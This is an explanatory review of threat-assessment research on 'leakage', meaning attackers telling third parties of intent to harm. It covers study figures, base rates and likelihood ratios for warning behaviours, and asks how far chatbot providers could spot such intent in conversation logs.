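# Recognizing leakage of targeted violence intent in AI conversations

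## What leakage is and how threat assessment works

Leakage occurs when a person communicates to a third party an intent to harm a target. A teenager who tells a friend that he is going to attack his school has leaked, and so has a man who posts the name of the colleague he means to kill. The word comes from threat assessment, the practice of gathering information about a person of concern, judging whether they pose a danger, and managing that danger. Police, schools and employers do this work, often with psychologists. They care about leakage because it precedes a majority of attacks in several of the categories researchers have studied, and because it often comes early enough for someone to step in. The third party used to be a friend, a relative or a stranger on a website. Some people now tell a chatbot, and then the provider (the company that runs the chatbot and can read its conversations)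 may be the only party able to notice.

### Targeted violence, and threats made or posed

Threat assessment deals with targeted violence, which is planned violence against a person, group or place chosen in advance. Its opposite is affective or impulsive violence, such as a blow struck in a sudden quarrel. *Threat Assessment Glossary* (Bulling and Scalora, 2013) defines this as an unplanned response to a threat that the person perceives in the immediate surroundings. Most violence between individuals is impulsive, according to *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020). Looking for signs beforehand is of little use against it because the person has not prepared. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) write in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* that threat assessment does not work if a person shows no discernible signal of violent intent before the act.

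Most killings of spouses and partners come at the end of a long conflict and are not spontaneous, despite their reputation as crimes of passion, according to *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of 47 publications by Rumpf, Horn and colleagues (2024).

In work on targeted violence, threat assessors distinguish making a threat from posing one. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995), an early guide for American police, observes that some people who make threats go on to pose one, many do not, and some who pose a threat never make one. People make threats to let off steam, to frighten someone or to get help. Bulling and Scalora record that practitioners call people who threaten but never intend to act "howlers", and people who intend violence and behave in ways that bring it closer "hunters".

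Cases from the US Secret Service, which protects the president and other leaders, support the distinction. In *Threat Assessment*, Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999) report that the service has investigated thousands of threats against the people it protects, and that very few of those who made the threats ever tried to harm one of them. They also report that none of the 43 people who attacked an American public figure over the previous fifty years had communicated a threat directly to the target. This finding can't be generalized to other victims, because direct threats predict violence better the closer the relationship between the two people. Threats against a former partner or a coworker deserve to be taken very seriously.

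### From presidents to schools

In KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the psychologist Robert Fein recalls four cases that never made the news but all ended in prosecution, and that led the Secret Service's leaders to want to know more about how the people in such cases behave. Fein and a Secret Service agent, Bryan Vossekuil, began the Exceptional Case Study Project in 1992. The five-year study covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or approached in order to attack, a prominent American public figure between 1949 and 1996. Sixty-seven of them had acted alone. The researchers asked how each person had arrived at the idea, chosen the target and planned the attack, what the person had told others beforehand, and what part mental illness had played.

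Fein and Vossekuil (2000), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, list "there is a profile of the assassin" as the first myth about these attackers. Their ages ranged from 16 to 73, almost half had attended college or graduate school, and few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. However, almost all had a history of grievances, and many had told someone else of their interest in attacking a public figure. *Assassination in the United States* (1999), the academic paper from the project, concludes that every attack and near-attack came at the end of an understandable process of thinking and action, and that other people could often have noticed this process.

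In May 1998, the FBI's National Center for the Analysis of Violent Crime began studying school shootings and foiled attempts, eventually 18 of them. The killings at Columbine High School in April 1999 made the work urgent, and that July the center invited 160 teachers, police officers, prosecutors and mental health specialists to a symposium in Leesburg, Virginia. The attendees included someone from each of the 18 schools who had known the shooter or would-be shooter personally. The resulting report, *The School Shooter*, by the FBI agent Mary Ellen O'Toole, introduced the term leakage. Parents and schools wanted a list of danger signs, but the report said that no such profile or checklist exists. Many teenagers who will never hurt anyone show traits that would be on it. The Secret Service and the US Department of Education then adapted the Secret Service's method for assessing threats to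 presidents for use in schools, and published it as *Threat Assessment in Schools*.

### Why assessors study conduct

A profile describes the kind of person who attacks. Borum and colleagues compare the old profile of the American presidential assassin, which specified a man, with Lynette Fromme and Sara Jane Moore, two women who each tried to kill a president. The profile excludes them and fits about half the population, nearly all of it harmless. So the assessor asks instead whether this person has recently done anything that suggests movement towards an attack on a particular target.

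The standard description of movement toward an attack is the pathway to violence. It begins with a grievance, a highly personal sense of having suffered a wrong. Ideation follows, when the person starts to see violence as an acceptable and useful answer to the grievance. Next come research and planning, in which the person looks for information about the target, and then preparation, the practical steps an attack would need. The last two stages are the breach, when the person gets past security or some other boundary, and the attack. People can move backwards along the pathway as well as forwards. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden tell investigators to judge whether someone is moving toward or away from an attack, and what could change the direction.

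An assessment in this tradition is closer to an investigation than to a test. Borum and colleagues give ten questions for it. Some concern what the person has said and done, including what prompted the statement or act that drew attention, what they have told anyone about their intentions, whether they have shown an interest in earlier attacks or attackers, and whether they have harassed or followed anybody. Others concern the person's situation, such as a recent loss, despair, the ability to carry out a plan, or a coming event that might make an attack more likely. Others concern whether the person's actions match their account and whether people who know them are worried. The investigator is supposed to interview acquaintances, check records, and consider whether the original informant is telling the truth, because people sometimes invent a threat to get someone else into trouble. An investigator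 with only a conversation log could answer only some of these questions.

Management follows assessment and does not have to involve arrest. Prosecution is sometimes the best protection for the target, but Fein, Vossekuil and Holden also recommend enlisting family, friends and mental health services to help the person being assessed find something else to live for. They warn that even an interview can do harm if a desperate person takes it as a sign that time is running out.

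### Leakage and leaking

O'Toole originally defined leakage broadly, as a student revealing, intentionally or not, any clue to feelings, fantasies, attitudes or intentions that might signal a coming act of violence. The clue could be a boast, an essay, a doodle or a tattoo. Eleven years later, she and the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy narrowed the definition in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011). Their version, which is the one used in the first sentence above, requires an intent to do harm, a target, and communication to a third party. Telling the target is a direct threat, not leakage.

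Meloy and O'Toole left the means of communication open. Their list runs from spoken remarks through diaries, emails and tweets to "future means of social communication that are yet to be invented", which seems to fit a chatbot. It is less clear whether software counts as a third party, since they wrote that third parties are "typically other people". They also required that professionals could have discovered the leak before the act, which helps the case for including chatbots. They counted diaries, and a chat log that a provider can read, and might pass on, meets this condition more easily than a diary in a locked drawer.

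Meloy and O'Toole suggest a mixture of motives for leaking a plan that depends on secrecy. Some people leak for excitement, attention or a sense of power, while others are anxious about what they are going to do or cannot contain their emotion. Meloy and O'Toole reject the popular idea that leakers generally want somebody to stop them, but they base this judgement on casework and offer no measurements to support it.

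German researchers also use a much broader term, "leaking." Rumpf and colleagues define it as any statement or action that reveals fantasies, thoughts or plans of an attack, or shows interest in similar attacks, approval of them, or preparation for one. Direct threats are included. A third party who might disapprove must be able to observe the behaviour early enough to intervene. A pupil who collects articles about a past school shooting and speaks admiringly of the gunman is therefore leaking, but there is no leakage unless he tells someone he intends to do the same. When Rumpf and colleagues applied the definition of leaking to partner homicide, they also counted suicide attempts connected with the relationship.

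American work makes the same distinction but calls both kinds leakage. *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) analyzes 319 people who carried out domestic terrorist attacks in the United States. It measures "narrow" leakage (a warning, threat or announcement, or the use of social media before or during the attack) separately from "broad" leakage, which adds extremist symbols and a notable interest in firearms or mass violence. Under the broad measure, anyone obsessed with mass violence has leaked by definition, so Hagy could not test whether such an obsession makes broad leakage more likely.

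Hagy also describes a case that counts as leakage under any definition. A Maryland teenager wrote a document outlining two school shootings and told someone who had been in hospital with him about it. That person went to the police, who arrested the teenager in April 2024.

Such loosely defined terms make figures hard to compare. A wide definition will include more future attackers than a narrow one, but also far more people who are curious, morbid or unhappy. This matters a lot for chatbots because people bring that kind of curiosity and unhappiness to them.

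### The eight warning behaviours

Leakage is one of eight patterns of behavior that *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2012) proposes as signs that the risk of targeted violence is rising. The idea of warning behaviors grew out of research on people who sent strange communications to the British royal family or tried to approach its members. The table summarizes definitions from Almond and colleagues and from Guldimann and Meloy, with a fictional example of each.

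| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Fictional example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning, preparation or carrying out of an attack | A dismissed clerk writes a dated plan for an attack on his old office. |
| Fixation | A growing, pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life decline | A student talks for months about one teacher's "betrayal", drops her friends and stops handing in work. |
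| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, as the agent of a cause, or as the heir of earlier attackers | A teenager takes a past killer's name as his username and calls himself the man's successor. |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack, often to test one's own capacity for it | A man who has never been in a fight beats up a stranger. |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity connected with the target, even if each act is harmless | A woman who wrote to her mayor twice a year now writes daily and attends every public meeting. |
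| Leakage | Communication to a third party of an intent to harm a target | An apprentice tells his cousin that he is going to kill his foreman. |
| Last resort | Distress or desperation that leaves violence, in the person's eyes, as the only option, and soon | A father who has lost a custody case writes that there is only one way left and it has to be this week. |
| Direct threat | A threat of violence communicated to the target (many researchers also count one made to the police) | The apprentice sends the foreman a message saying that he will kill him. |

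Meloy and O'Toole wanted the list to replace gut feeling with structured professional judgement, in which the assessor works through fixed headings and then decides the case rather than adding up a score. Guldimann and Meloy call the behaviours patterns for analysis, and a single act can fit two of them. For example, a video of someone posing with a weapon may be both pathway and identification behaviour. The patterns are all current and can change, unlike a criminal record or an unhappy childhood. Comparison studies are needed to show how well the patterns separate attackers from other troubled people, and in 2011 there were hardly any.

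Leakage is rarely the first warning sign. In *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence*, Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues (2025) reviewed police and court files on 11 attacks at German schools and coded only what other people had noticed at the time. In all 11 cases, somebody had noticed another warning behaviour before the first leakage or direct threat. Meloy and O'Toole advise against judging a leak in isolation because an assessor who does not look for further leaks and other warning behaviours will probably misjudge the case.

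### Base rates and the accuracy of a warning sign

Four terms describe the statistical problem that arises from applying any warning sign to a large number of people. The base rate is the share of those people (for a chatbot, the share of all its users) who will attack. Sensitivity is the share of real attackers that a test catches, and specificity is the share of harmless people that it clears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are real attackers, which is what a police officer who receives a name would most like to know.

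A warning sign can be fairly sensitive and still have a very low positive predictive value. Rumpf and colleagues report that earlier violence against a partner preceded 67% to 75% of partner homicides, so a search for such violence would find most of the killers. But far less than 1% of cases of partner violence end in a death, so nearly everyone the search found would never kill.

When attackers are rare, even an accurate test flags mostly harmless people. Suppose one pupil in 10,000 is going to attack, and a test identifies every attacker but wrongly flags 1% of harmless pupils. It will flag the attacker and about 100 others, which is a positive predictive value of roughly 1%. If the same test is given to only 200 pupils, all of whom have already worried a teacher, and the attacker is among them, it will flag the attacker and about two others. The positive predictive value rises to about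 a third because the base rate is higher, even though the test is no more accurate.

Borum and colleagues concluded early that statistical formulas will probably never be useful for predicting events as rare as school or workplace killings, because high accuracy is close to mathematically impossible. They thought people still had to act on threats. An employer, for example, cannot ignore a worker's threat to kill a supervisor just because such killings almost never happen. Guldimann and Meloy address this problem by separating prevention from prediction. They compare threat assessment to public health in the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors tried to protect the most vulnerable people without predicting which of them would fall ill.

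This answer is reasonable when a frightened friend or teacher has already told an assessor about one person. A provider that scans all its conversations faces the same problem as the school with 10,000 pupils, but with millions of users, and it has to find the person before anybody can assess them.

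## How often attackers reveal their intent beforehand

A provider can find a future attacker in its logs only if the attacker has said something about their intent. To estimate how often attackers do this, researchers review the surviving records of known attackers and count how many revealed their intent to someone before the attack. Most published estimates fall between about 45% and 85%, and much of the variation comes from what each team decided to count.

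### Mass shooters and school attackers

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings that killed at least four people in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Ten trained coders worked from public material, including diaries, manifestos, social media posts, court and police records, and press reports. At least three of them coded each item independently, and the lead researchers settled disagreements. The study defined leakage as any communication of intent to do harm made to a third party before the shooting.

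By this measure, 79 of the 170 shooters (46.5%) leaked violent intent. Of those 79, 35 had mentioned a shooting and 44 had threatened violence in general terms. So in the records, only about one shooter in five told anyone about a shooting.

Of the 79 shooters who leaked their intent, 52 did so in person, ten online, six by telephone or text message, and the rest through letters, other writing or some other means. The period starts long before the internet, but even if all ten online leakers were among the 101 shooters from 1999 onwards, they would make up only a tenth of that group. The overall leakage rate was 43.5% up to 1998 and 48.5% afterwards, which is not a statistically significant difference.

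Younger shooters leaked much more often. Of the 21 aged 20 or under, 18 leaked, compared with 61 of the 149 older ones. Leakage also varied with the place of attack. Of the 13 people who attacked a school (kindergarten to 12th grade), 12 leaked, compared with 25 of 52 at workplaces, 4 of 9 at colleges and 2 of 14 outdoors. School attackers may leak more partly because they spend their days among people who know them. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026), which uses a later version of the same database with 202 shooters up to 2025, reports that 88% of school shooters already had a connection to the place they attacked, compared with 29% of those who attacked outdoors. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because college shooters had such a connection just as often and fewer than half of them leaked.

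*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used better records on fewer people and found leakage in 35 of 63 cases (56%). Seven of the eight shooters under 18 had leaked their intent, as had 28 of the 55 adults. The cases came from an FBI list of 160 "active shooter" incidents from 2000 to 2013, defined as shootings in progress in a public place where police or bystanders could still have affected the outcome. The study included only cases whose police files held enough background, such as interviews with relatives or employment records, and excluded fights that had escalated. Two researchers coded each file separately, a third person also read it, and the three agreed on a single set of answers.

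Many of these leaks were vague. One shooter talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family", and another expressed interest in becoming a sniper like a character in a novel. Forty of the 63 shooters had a particular target, but the leak concerned that target in only 16 of those cases.

James Silver, the lead author of the FBI study, also worked on *Foreshadowing Targeted Violence* (2018), which covers 115 people who committed public mass murder in the United States between 1990 and 2014. It sorts leakage into written statements and spoken statements, either to the public or to family or friends. Of the 115 attackers, 58% leaked their intent, and those with a grievance against a person or organisation were more likely to do so. According to Peterson and colleagues, Silver's team looked for demographic differences between attackers who leaked and those who didn't, and concluded that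 leakers fit no profile.

The US Secret Service reports still higher figures for schools. Peterson and colleagues cite its study of 37 school shootings, in which at least one other person knew about the attack in advance in 81% of cases. In a newer Secret Service study, 83% of attackers had threatened a target or communicated an intention to attack, according to Deisinger's *Summary of USSS Protecting America's Schools Study (2019)*. The two figures measure different things, because a pupil can know of a plan without hearing about it from the person planning it, and the 83% includes direct threats as well as leakage.

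### Terrorists who act alone and people who kill a partner

Most lone-actor terrorists let others know something beforehand, but often only their beliefs. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) cites work by Gill and colleagues (2014) on 119 people who carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. Other people knew of the person's extremist beliefs in 79% of cases. Family and friends knew of a specific intent to engage in terrorism in 64%, and someone knew details of the preparations in 58%. The 64% figure comes closest to Meloy and O'Toole's definition of leakage.

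Rose and Morrison then examined the court records of 31 people in the United States whose actions or plans between 2014 and 2019 were inspired by the Islamic State (ISIS). They separated statements of support for violence from statements of intent and from details of a plan. The people in the study mostly expressed support in public writing online, but they tended to reveal intent and details in offline conversations with people they believed were fellow sympathisers, who in some cases were undercover FBI agents. A search of public posts would therefore have found many statements of support for violence but missed many of the plans.

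Estimates vary most for intimate partner homicide. Rumpf and colleagues found 39 publications that reported some announcement of the killing, in 16% to 97% of cases and between one day and two years beforehand. These announcements include death threats to the victim and acts such as pointing a gun at her, and the original studies rarely separate what the killer told the victim from what he told others. Two studies that did report leakage put it at 37% of homicides in close relationships. The lower figure makes sense because someone who wants to frighten or control a partner has good reason to threaten the partner directly.

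### Why the figures differ

The table compares the main results. Those from Gill and colleagues and from Meloy and Gill are given as Rose and Morrison report them. Meloy and Gill applied the TRAP-18, a risk assessment tool for terrorism, to 111 lone actors.

| Source | Attackers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass public shooters | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | 46.5% |
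| Peterson and colleagues | The same 170 | Telling a third party of an intended shooting | 21% |
| Silver and colleagues | 63 US active shooters | Clues given to a third party that may signal violent intent | 56% |
| *Foreshadowing Targeted Violence* | 115 US public mass murderers | Written or spoken statements suggesting coming violence | 58% |
| Secret Service, in Peterson and colleagues | 37 US school shootings | At least one other person knew in advance | 81% |
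| Secret Service, in Deisinger | US school attackers | A threat to a target, or an intention communicated to anyone | 83% |
| Gill and colleagues, in Rose and Morrison | 119 lone-actor terrorists, including planners | Family and friends knew of a specific intent | 64% |
| Meloy and Gill, in Rose and Morrison | 111 lone-actor terrorists | Leakage as the TRAP-18 defines it | 85% |
| Two studies in Rumpf and colleagues | People who killed someone close to them | Leakage | 37% |

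A broader definition of leakage can more than double the reported rate. Among the same 170 shooters, the rate is 46.5% if a general threat of violence counts as leakage and 21% if it doesn't. The FBI study defines leakage inconsistently. Its appendix defines it as telling a third party of an intent to harm someone, but its main text also includes innuendo, boasts about being able to hurt people, and clues in poems or school assignments.

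The leakage rate also depends on which attackers are in the sample. A sample with many teenagers or school attacks will show more leakage than one of middle-aged men who shot people in the street. Compared with the 97 cases it left out, the 63 cases in the FBI study were more likely to have happened at a school, college or place of worship, and they had more deaths on average. Its 56% leakage rate may therefore be a little high for active shooters as a whole.

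The quality of the records may also affect how often leakage is found. Peterson and colleagues cite a study of the 15 deadliest shootings between 1998 and 2018, which found that 87% of the perpetrators had leaked violent thoughts or intent. In their own data, shooters who leaked killed 8.5 people on average, and those who did not killed 6.1. People who leak may carry out worse attacks. But journalists and investigators also search much more thoroughly after an attack with many victims, and they find remarks that nobody would have looked for after a smaller one. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

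More than half of the 170 people in the 2021 count had no recorded leak, so the count does not fully support Peterson and Densley's claim that mass shooters "rarely act without warning" and leak their intentions beforehand. The claim is easier to defend if "warning" also covers signs such as withdrawal, agitation and suicidal thoughts.

### A cry for help or a bid for fame

Peterson and colleagues tested two explanations for leakage. If it is a cry for help, people who leak should more often be suicidal, depressed or in treatment. If it is a way to seek fame, they should more often have planned elaborately, studied earlier massacres or staged the attack as a performance. The answer matters because schools and employers usually respond to a leak with punishment, and expelling or prosecuting a suicidal person may make the crisis worse.

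The results supported the idea that leakage is a cry for help. Of the 53 shooters who had been suicidal before the attack, 35 leaked, compared with 15 of the 47 who showed no sign of suicidality. Of the 49 who had received counselling, 36 leaked. Peterson and colleagues also used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with leakage while holding the others constant. Shooters who had received counselling had 7 times the odds of leaking, and those who had been suicidal had 3.7 times the odds. (Odds are the number who leaked divided by the number who did not, so seven times the odds is less than seven times the probability.) These estimates are rough because there were so few cases, and the plausible range for the counselling figure is 2 to about 25 times. Shooters whose crime involved psychosis had lower odds of leaking.

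Fame-seeking showed no association with leakage in the regression. In the raw counts, 27 of the 40 shooters with an interest in past mass violence leaked, and those who planned heavily or made the attack a performance also leaked more often than others. Those differences disappeared once the regression controlled for age, location and other factors. Only 12 shooters had fame as a motive. Eight of them leaked, about the same proportion as among the suicidal shooters, but a group of 12 is far too small to rule out a real effect.

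Hagy, however, found that among 319 domestic terrorists, fame-seekers were about three times as likely as other offenders to leak in her narrow sense, and people obsessed with mass violence were about seven times as likely. But her narrow sense includes livestreaming the attack itself, which fame-seekers have an obvious reason to do and which gives nobody any warning. Hagy also had to replace missing information with the most common value for each variable. Her result keeps the fame explanation open, at least for terrorists, but it doesn't overturn the finding on mass shooters.

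Calling leakage a "cry for help" goes beyond the evidence. Suicidal shooters leaked more often, but this does not mean they leaked to get help, and only 3 of the 79 leaked to a mental health professional. Coders may also find more leaks among people who had counselling simply because counselling leaves notes and witnesses.

Peterson and Densley report that 35.5% of mass shooters killed themselves during the attack and another 20% provoked the police into using lethal force. They liken these attacks to suicide crises with added violence toward others, and they want threat assessment teams to include suicide prevention in their work. On this view, someone who hears a leak should consider the speaker's safety as well as the target's, whatever the motive.

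### Who hears, and why they say nothing

Attackers who reveal their intent mostly tell people from their everyday lives. Among the 79 shooters who leaked their intent in the study by Peterson and colleagues, 15 told a coworker or boss, 14 a wife or girlfriend, 8 a friend or neighbour, 7 a classmate and 6 a member of their immediate family. Five told a bartender or waitress, as many as told the police and mental health professionals combined. School shooters mostly told a peer, a girlfriend or an acquaintance.

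Few people who heard leakage reported it to the police. Silver and colleagues studied how people responded to any behaviour that worried them, from angry outbursts to leakage. In 83% of cases at least one person spoke to the future shooter about it, and in 54% at least one person did nothing. These figures overlap because several people usually noticed something. Someone reported a worrying behaviour to the police in 41% of cases, but no bystander reported a leak to the police in any of the 35 cases with leakage. People reported direct threats slightly more often, notifying the police in 4 of the 22 cases with a threat or an intimidating confrontation.

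Silver and colleagues suggest that loyalty, disbelief and fear of the consequences keep people from reporting. The person most likely to notice is a partner, relative or friend, who has the most to lose by being wrong. Hearers may also worry about overreacting, or not know what the police would do with the information. Deisinger lists similar reasons from the Secret Service's work on schools. In 66% of cases there, someone observed a threatening communication or behaviour and did not act. Some were afraid, some did not believe the attacker, some misjudged when or where the attack would happen, and others thought they had talked the attacker out of it. This last reason fits the FBI's finding that the most common response was to speak to the future shooter.

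The people who had noticed something worrying about each active shooter were also scattered, coming on average from three different groups, such as family, friends and coworkers. A coworker and a sister might each have heard a different bitter remark without knowing what the other had heard.

Peterson and colleagues point to evidence that anonymous reporting systems increase reporting in schools, and argue that trust between pupils and adults can weaken the code of silence. They also warn that a harsh response to one leak may teach others to keep quiet. Peterson and Densley add that both imitation and new leakage rise sharply in the weeks after a highly publicised attack, so local authorities need staff ready to sort the extra reports quickly. Reviewers at a chatbot provider would have no friendship with the user to protect, but they too would be unsure what a remark means.

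### The limits of looking back

Hindsight pushes the counts up, because everyone who codes these cases knows how they ended, and witnesses go back over old conversations looking for what they missed. A remark made at the petrol station about killing "a family" means something different after a shooting. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that some facts seem significant in retrospect when their significance may not have been clear at the time. Gaps in the records have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger. Peterson and colleagues note that some shooters may have leaked without the information ever becoming public, and a friend who heard a plan and kept quiet has good reason not to admit it later.

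Samples of averted plots also tend to overstate how often planners leak, because the police often learn of a plot through a leak, as they did with the Maryland teenager in Hagy's account. The 119 people studied by Gill and colleagues and the 31 studied by Rose and Morrison both include some who planned an attack but did not carry it out. Samples of completed attacks understate how often planners leak, because they omit anyone the police stopped after a leak was reported. Silver and colleagues recommend that future research compare completed attacks with disrupted ones.

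The most serious gap in these counts is that they leave out people who said similar things but never attacked anyone. The share of attackers who leaked is therefore at best an estimate of sensitivity, and cannot be used to estimate specificity. Even the regressions in Peterson and colleagues compare shooters who leaked with shooters who did not. Silver and colleagues warn against treating the behaviours they describe as predictive, and Rumpf and colleagues point out that announcements of a killing are far more common than partner homicides. A finding that 56% of active shooters leaked is compatible with one leaker in ten going on to attack, or one in a hundred thousand. To narrow that range, researchers need a sample of people who leaked but did not attack.

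## How well warning behaviours separate attackers from others

Researchers cannot estimate how likely someone who leaks violent intent is to attack from counts of known attackers alone. They would also need to know how many people have ever said something similar, and nobody has a list of those people.

School threats give a rough idea of how long that list would be. Ahlig and colleagues cite four threats per school across 16,845 schools in Texas between 2021 and 2022, or about 67,000 threats. They also cite 675 attacks at schools in the whole United States from 2020 to 2022. Even if every one of those attacks had happened in Texas and followed one of those threats, only about one threat in a hundred would have ended in an attack. The true share is almost certainly far lower.

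The American psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues designed a method for school staff to sort threats into two kinds. Transient threats are made in anger or as a joke, and the pupil does not mean to carry them out. Substantive threats come with a lasting intent to hurt someone. Almond and colleagues cite a study of this distinction by Burnette, Datta and Cornell (2018), in which the number of warning behaviours a pupil showed predicted violence. To tell the two kinds apart, staff need signs that are more common among pupils who will attack than among pupils who say the same things but won't attack.

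### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how well a warning behaviour separates attackers from others. It is the rate of the behaviour among attackers divided by its rate among comparable people who did not attack. If the ratio is 1, the behaviour is equally common in both groups and an assessor learns nothing from it. A ratio of 10 means the behaviour is ten times as common among attackers, while a ratio below 1 is evidence against an attack. An assessor multiplies the odds of an attack before anyone knew about the behaviour by the ratio to get the odds afterwards.

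*Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2014) gives the counts for this calculation. The study compared all nine people who attacked German secondary schools with a lethal weapon between 1999 and 2010 to 31 other students who had caused alarm but whom the authorities judged to have no serious intention of attacking. The researchers found the 31 through news reports and obtained their court and police files. These files existed because German authorities, after a series of school shootings, took almost every worrying incident to court as a deterrent.

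All nine shooters had leaked, but so had 28 of the 31 other students. The likelihood ratio for leakage is therefore 9/9 divided by 28/31, or about 1.1. All nine shooters had also shown pathway behaviour (research, planning or preparation), compared with 2 of the 31 other students, which gives a ratio of about 15.5.

Suppose one in every 100 students reported to a school is going to attack, so the odds for any one of them are 1 to 99. If the school learns that a reported student has leaked an intent to attack, the odds become 1.1 to 99, and the probability is still about 1%. If it instead learns that the student has shown pathway behaviour, the odds become 15.5 to 99, a probability of about 14%.

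### Who is in the comparison group

Leakage still carries information despite this result. Most of the 31 students were in the sample because they had said or written something threatening or worrying, so nearly all of them were bound to have leaked or made a direct threat, a problem Meloy and colleagues acknowledge. The ratio for leakage would have been much higher if they had compared the shooters with ordinary German pupils, most of whom have never told anyone that they are going to attack their school. The study does show that once a student has been noticed for leaking, the school has to look at something else to judge how serious the case is.

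The ratio for pathway behaviour is probably too high. To get a sharp contrast, the researchers left out any student whom police or psychiatrists had considered even a mild risk, and any student who might have been stopped by an intervention, such as police finding and confiscating weapons. These students are the most likely to have shown pathway behaviour without going on to attack, and a real school would have to deal with them. The definition of pathway behaviour also includes carrying out an attack, so every attacker automatically counts as having shown it.

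The coders knew which students had become shooters, and both groups were very small. Two students in 31 is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 21%. If the rate were about 21%, the ratio for pathway behaviour would be below 5.

Hindsight matters here too, because the police search a killer's home and computer much more thoroughly than those of a boy who made a threat. Ahlig and colleagues coded only what other people had noticed before the attack, and still found pathway behaviour, fixation, identification, last resort and leakage in all 11 of their German cases, but they had no comparison group. They also found that 37% of the warning behaviours in the files had been visible to others but had gone unnoticed.

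Ahlig and colleagues contrast their results with those of Abel and colleagues (2022), who used public records to study 20 American school attackers and found leakage in 65% of the cases but pathway behaviour in only 15% and fixation in 5%. They attribute the gap mainly to the difference between public and confidential records. If an assessor has only public information about a person, seeing no sign of planning is therefore weak evidence that the person isn't planning an attack.

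### Terrorists and the TRAP-18

Most comparison studies of adults concern terrorism and use the TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol), which Meloy developed. It covers the eight warning behaviours and ten "distal" characteristics, which usually develop over a longer period and include a personal grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, a failed career, a mental disorder and dependence on an online community. The assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown. The manual recommends monitoring the case if only distal characteristics are present, and active management if there is even one warning behaviour. Active management can include interviews, record checks and a safety plan.

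Meloy, Goodwill and colleagues (2019) used the TRAP-18 to compare 33 terrorist attackers in North America with 23 people who had worried the security authorities but had not attacked. Guldimann and Meloy report that pathway behaviour, identification, energy burst and last resort were significantly more common among the attackers, and direct threats were less common. Leakage and fixation did not separate the groups. The authorities had actively managed all 23 non-attackers, some of whom might otherwise have attacked. If so, the comparison group included people who resembled the attackers, and the study would have understated the differences.

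Two other studies did link leakage to attacks. Challacombe and Lucas (2019) compared 30 American "sovereign citizens" (people who deny that the government has authority over them) who had committed violent or dangerous acts with 28 who had committed only nonviolent crimes. Böckler and colleagues (2020) compared Islamist attackers in Germany with other convicted Islamist terrorists. According to Almond and colleagues, pathway behaviour, identification, leakage and last resort were associated with violence in both studies, while energy burst and novel aggression were associated with violence in one study and with its absence in the other.

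The studies most likely disagree about leakage because people entered their comparison groups in different ways. The nonviolent sovereign citizens and the other German convicts were included because they had committed crimes, whether or not they had told anyone of a plan to attack. The German students were included mostly because of what they had said, and the same may be true of many of the 23 people in the 2019 study. Leakage can distinguish attackers from people who came to notice in some other way, but it is of little use in distinguishing them from other people who leaked.

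Pathway behaviour, identification and last resort separated attackers from others in the school study and in all three terrorism studies. This is the most consistent result in the literature, although part of it follows from how researchers define pathway behaviour.

Challacombe and Lucas also added up the TRAP-18 items and used the total to classify each person as violent or nonviolent. They were right in 75.9% of cases. Calling everybody violent would have been right in 52% of cases, since 30 of the 58 people were violent. The total is a real improvement on that, but police forces and providers will deal with groups in which a much smaller share of people are violent.

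The evidence is also retrospective. Allely and Wicks (2022), in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, reviewed 17 papers, six of them case studies, and in all 17 the researchers had applied the TRAP-18 after the outcome was known. Guldimann and Meloy concede a clear authorship bias when developers study their own instrument and call for more independent research. The study of sovereign citizens is independent of Meloy, so its support for the TRAP-18 is more valuable than its size suggests.

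Meloy and Gill (2016) compared 67 lone-actor terrorists who carried out an attack with 44 whom the authorities stopped. Detectable pathway behaviour was present in 93% of the thwarted cases but only 72% of the completed ones. Plotters were probably easier to stop when others could see their preparations, so the difference does not mean that planning made anyone less dangerous.

### People who had already made a threat

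The largest comparison comes from Almond and colleagues, who studied people who had threatened violence, rather than terrorists or school shooters. They recruited 257 adults in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. All reported threatening violence against a person, group or organisation between 2015 and 2020. The researchers excluded people who had made the threat during a violent act or moments before one. Participants answered a question about each of the eight warning behaviours and were asked whether they had gone on to commit or attempt physical violence; 133 of the 257 said they had.

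The table gives the counts from this study and from Meloy and colleagues' study of German schools, with likelihood ratios calculated from those counts. It omits the ratio where nobody in the comparison group showed the behaviour, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

| Warning behaviour | School shooters (9) | Other students of concern (31) | Ratio | Violent threateners (133) | Nonviolent threateners (124) | Ratio |
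|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | 9 | 2 | 15.5 | 91 | 23 | 3.7 |
| Fixation | 8 of 8 known | 5 | 6.2 | 89 | 38 | 2.2 |
| Identification | 9 | 3 | 10.3 | 82 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Novel aggression | 5 | 1 | 17.2 | 83 | 19 | 4.1 |
| Energy burst | 2 | 0 | – | 86 | 21 | 3.8 |
| Leakage | 9 | 28 | 1.1 | 81 | 17 | 4.4 |
| Last resort | 7 | 0 | – | 81 | 23 | 3.3 |
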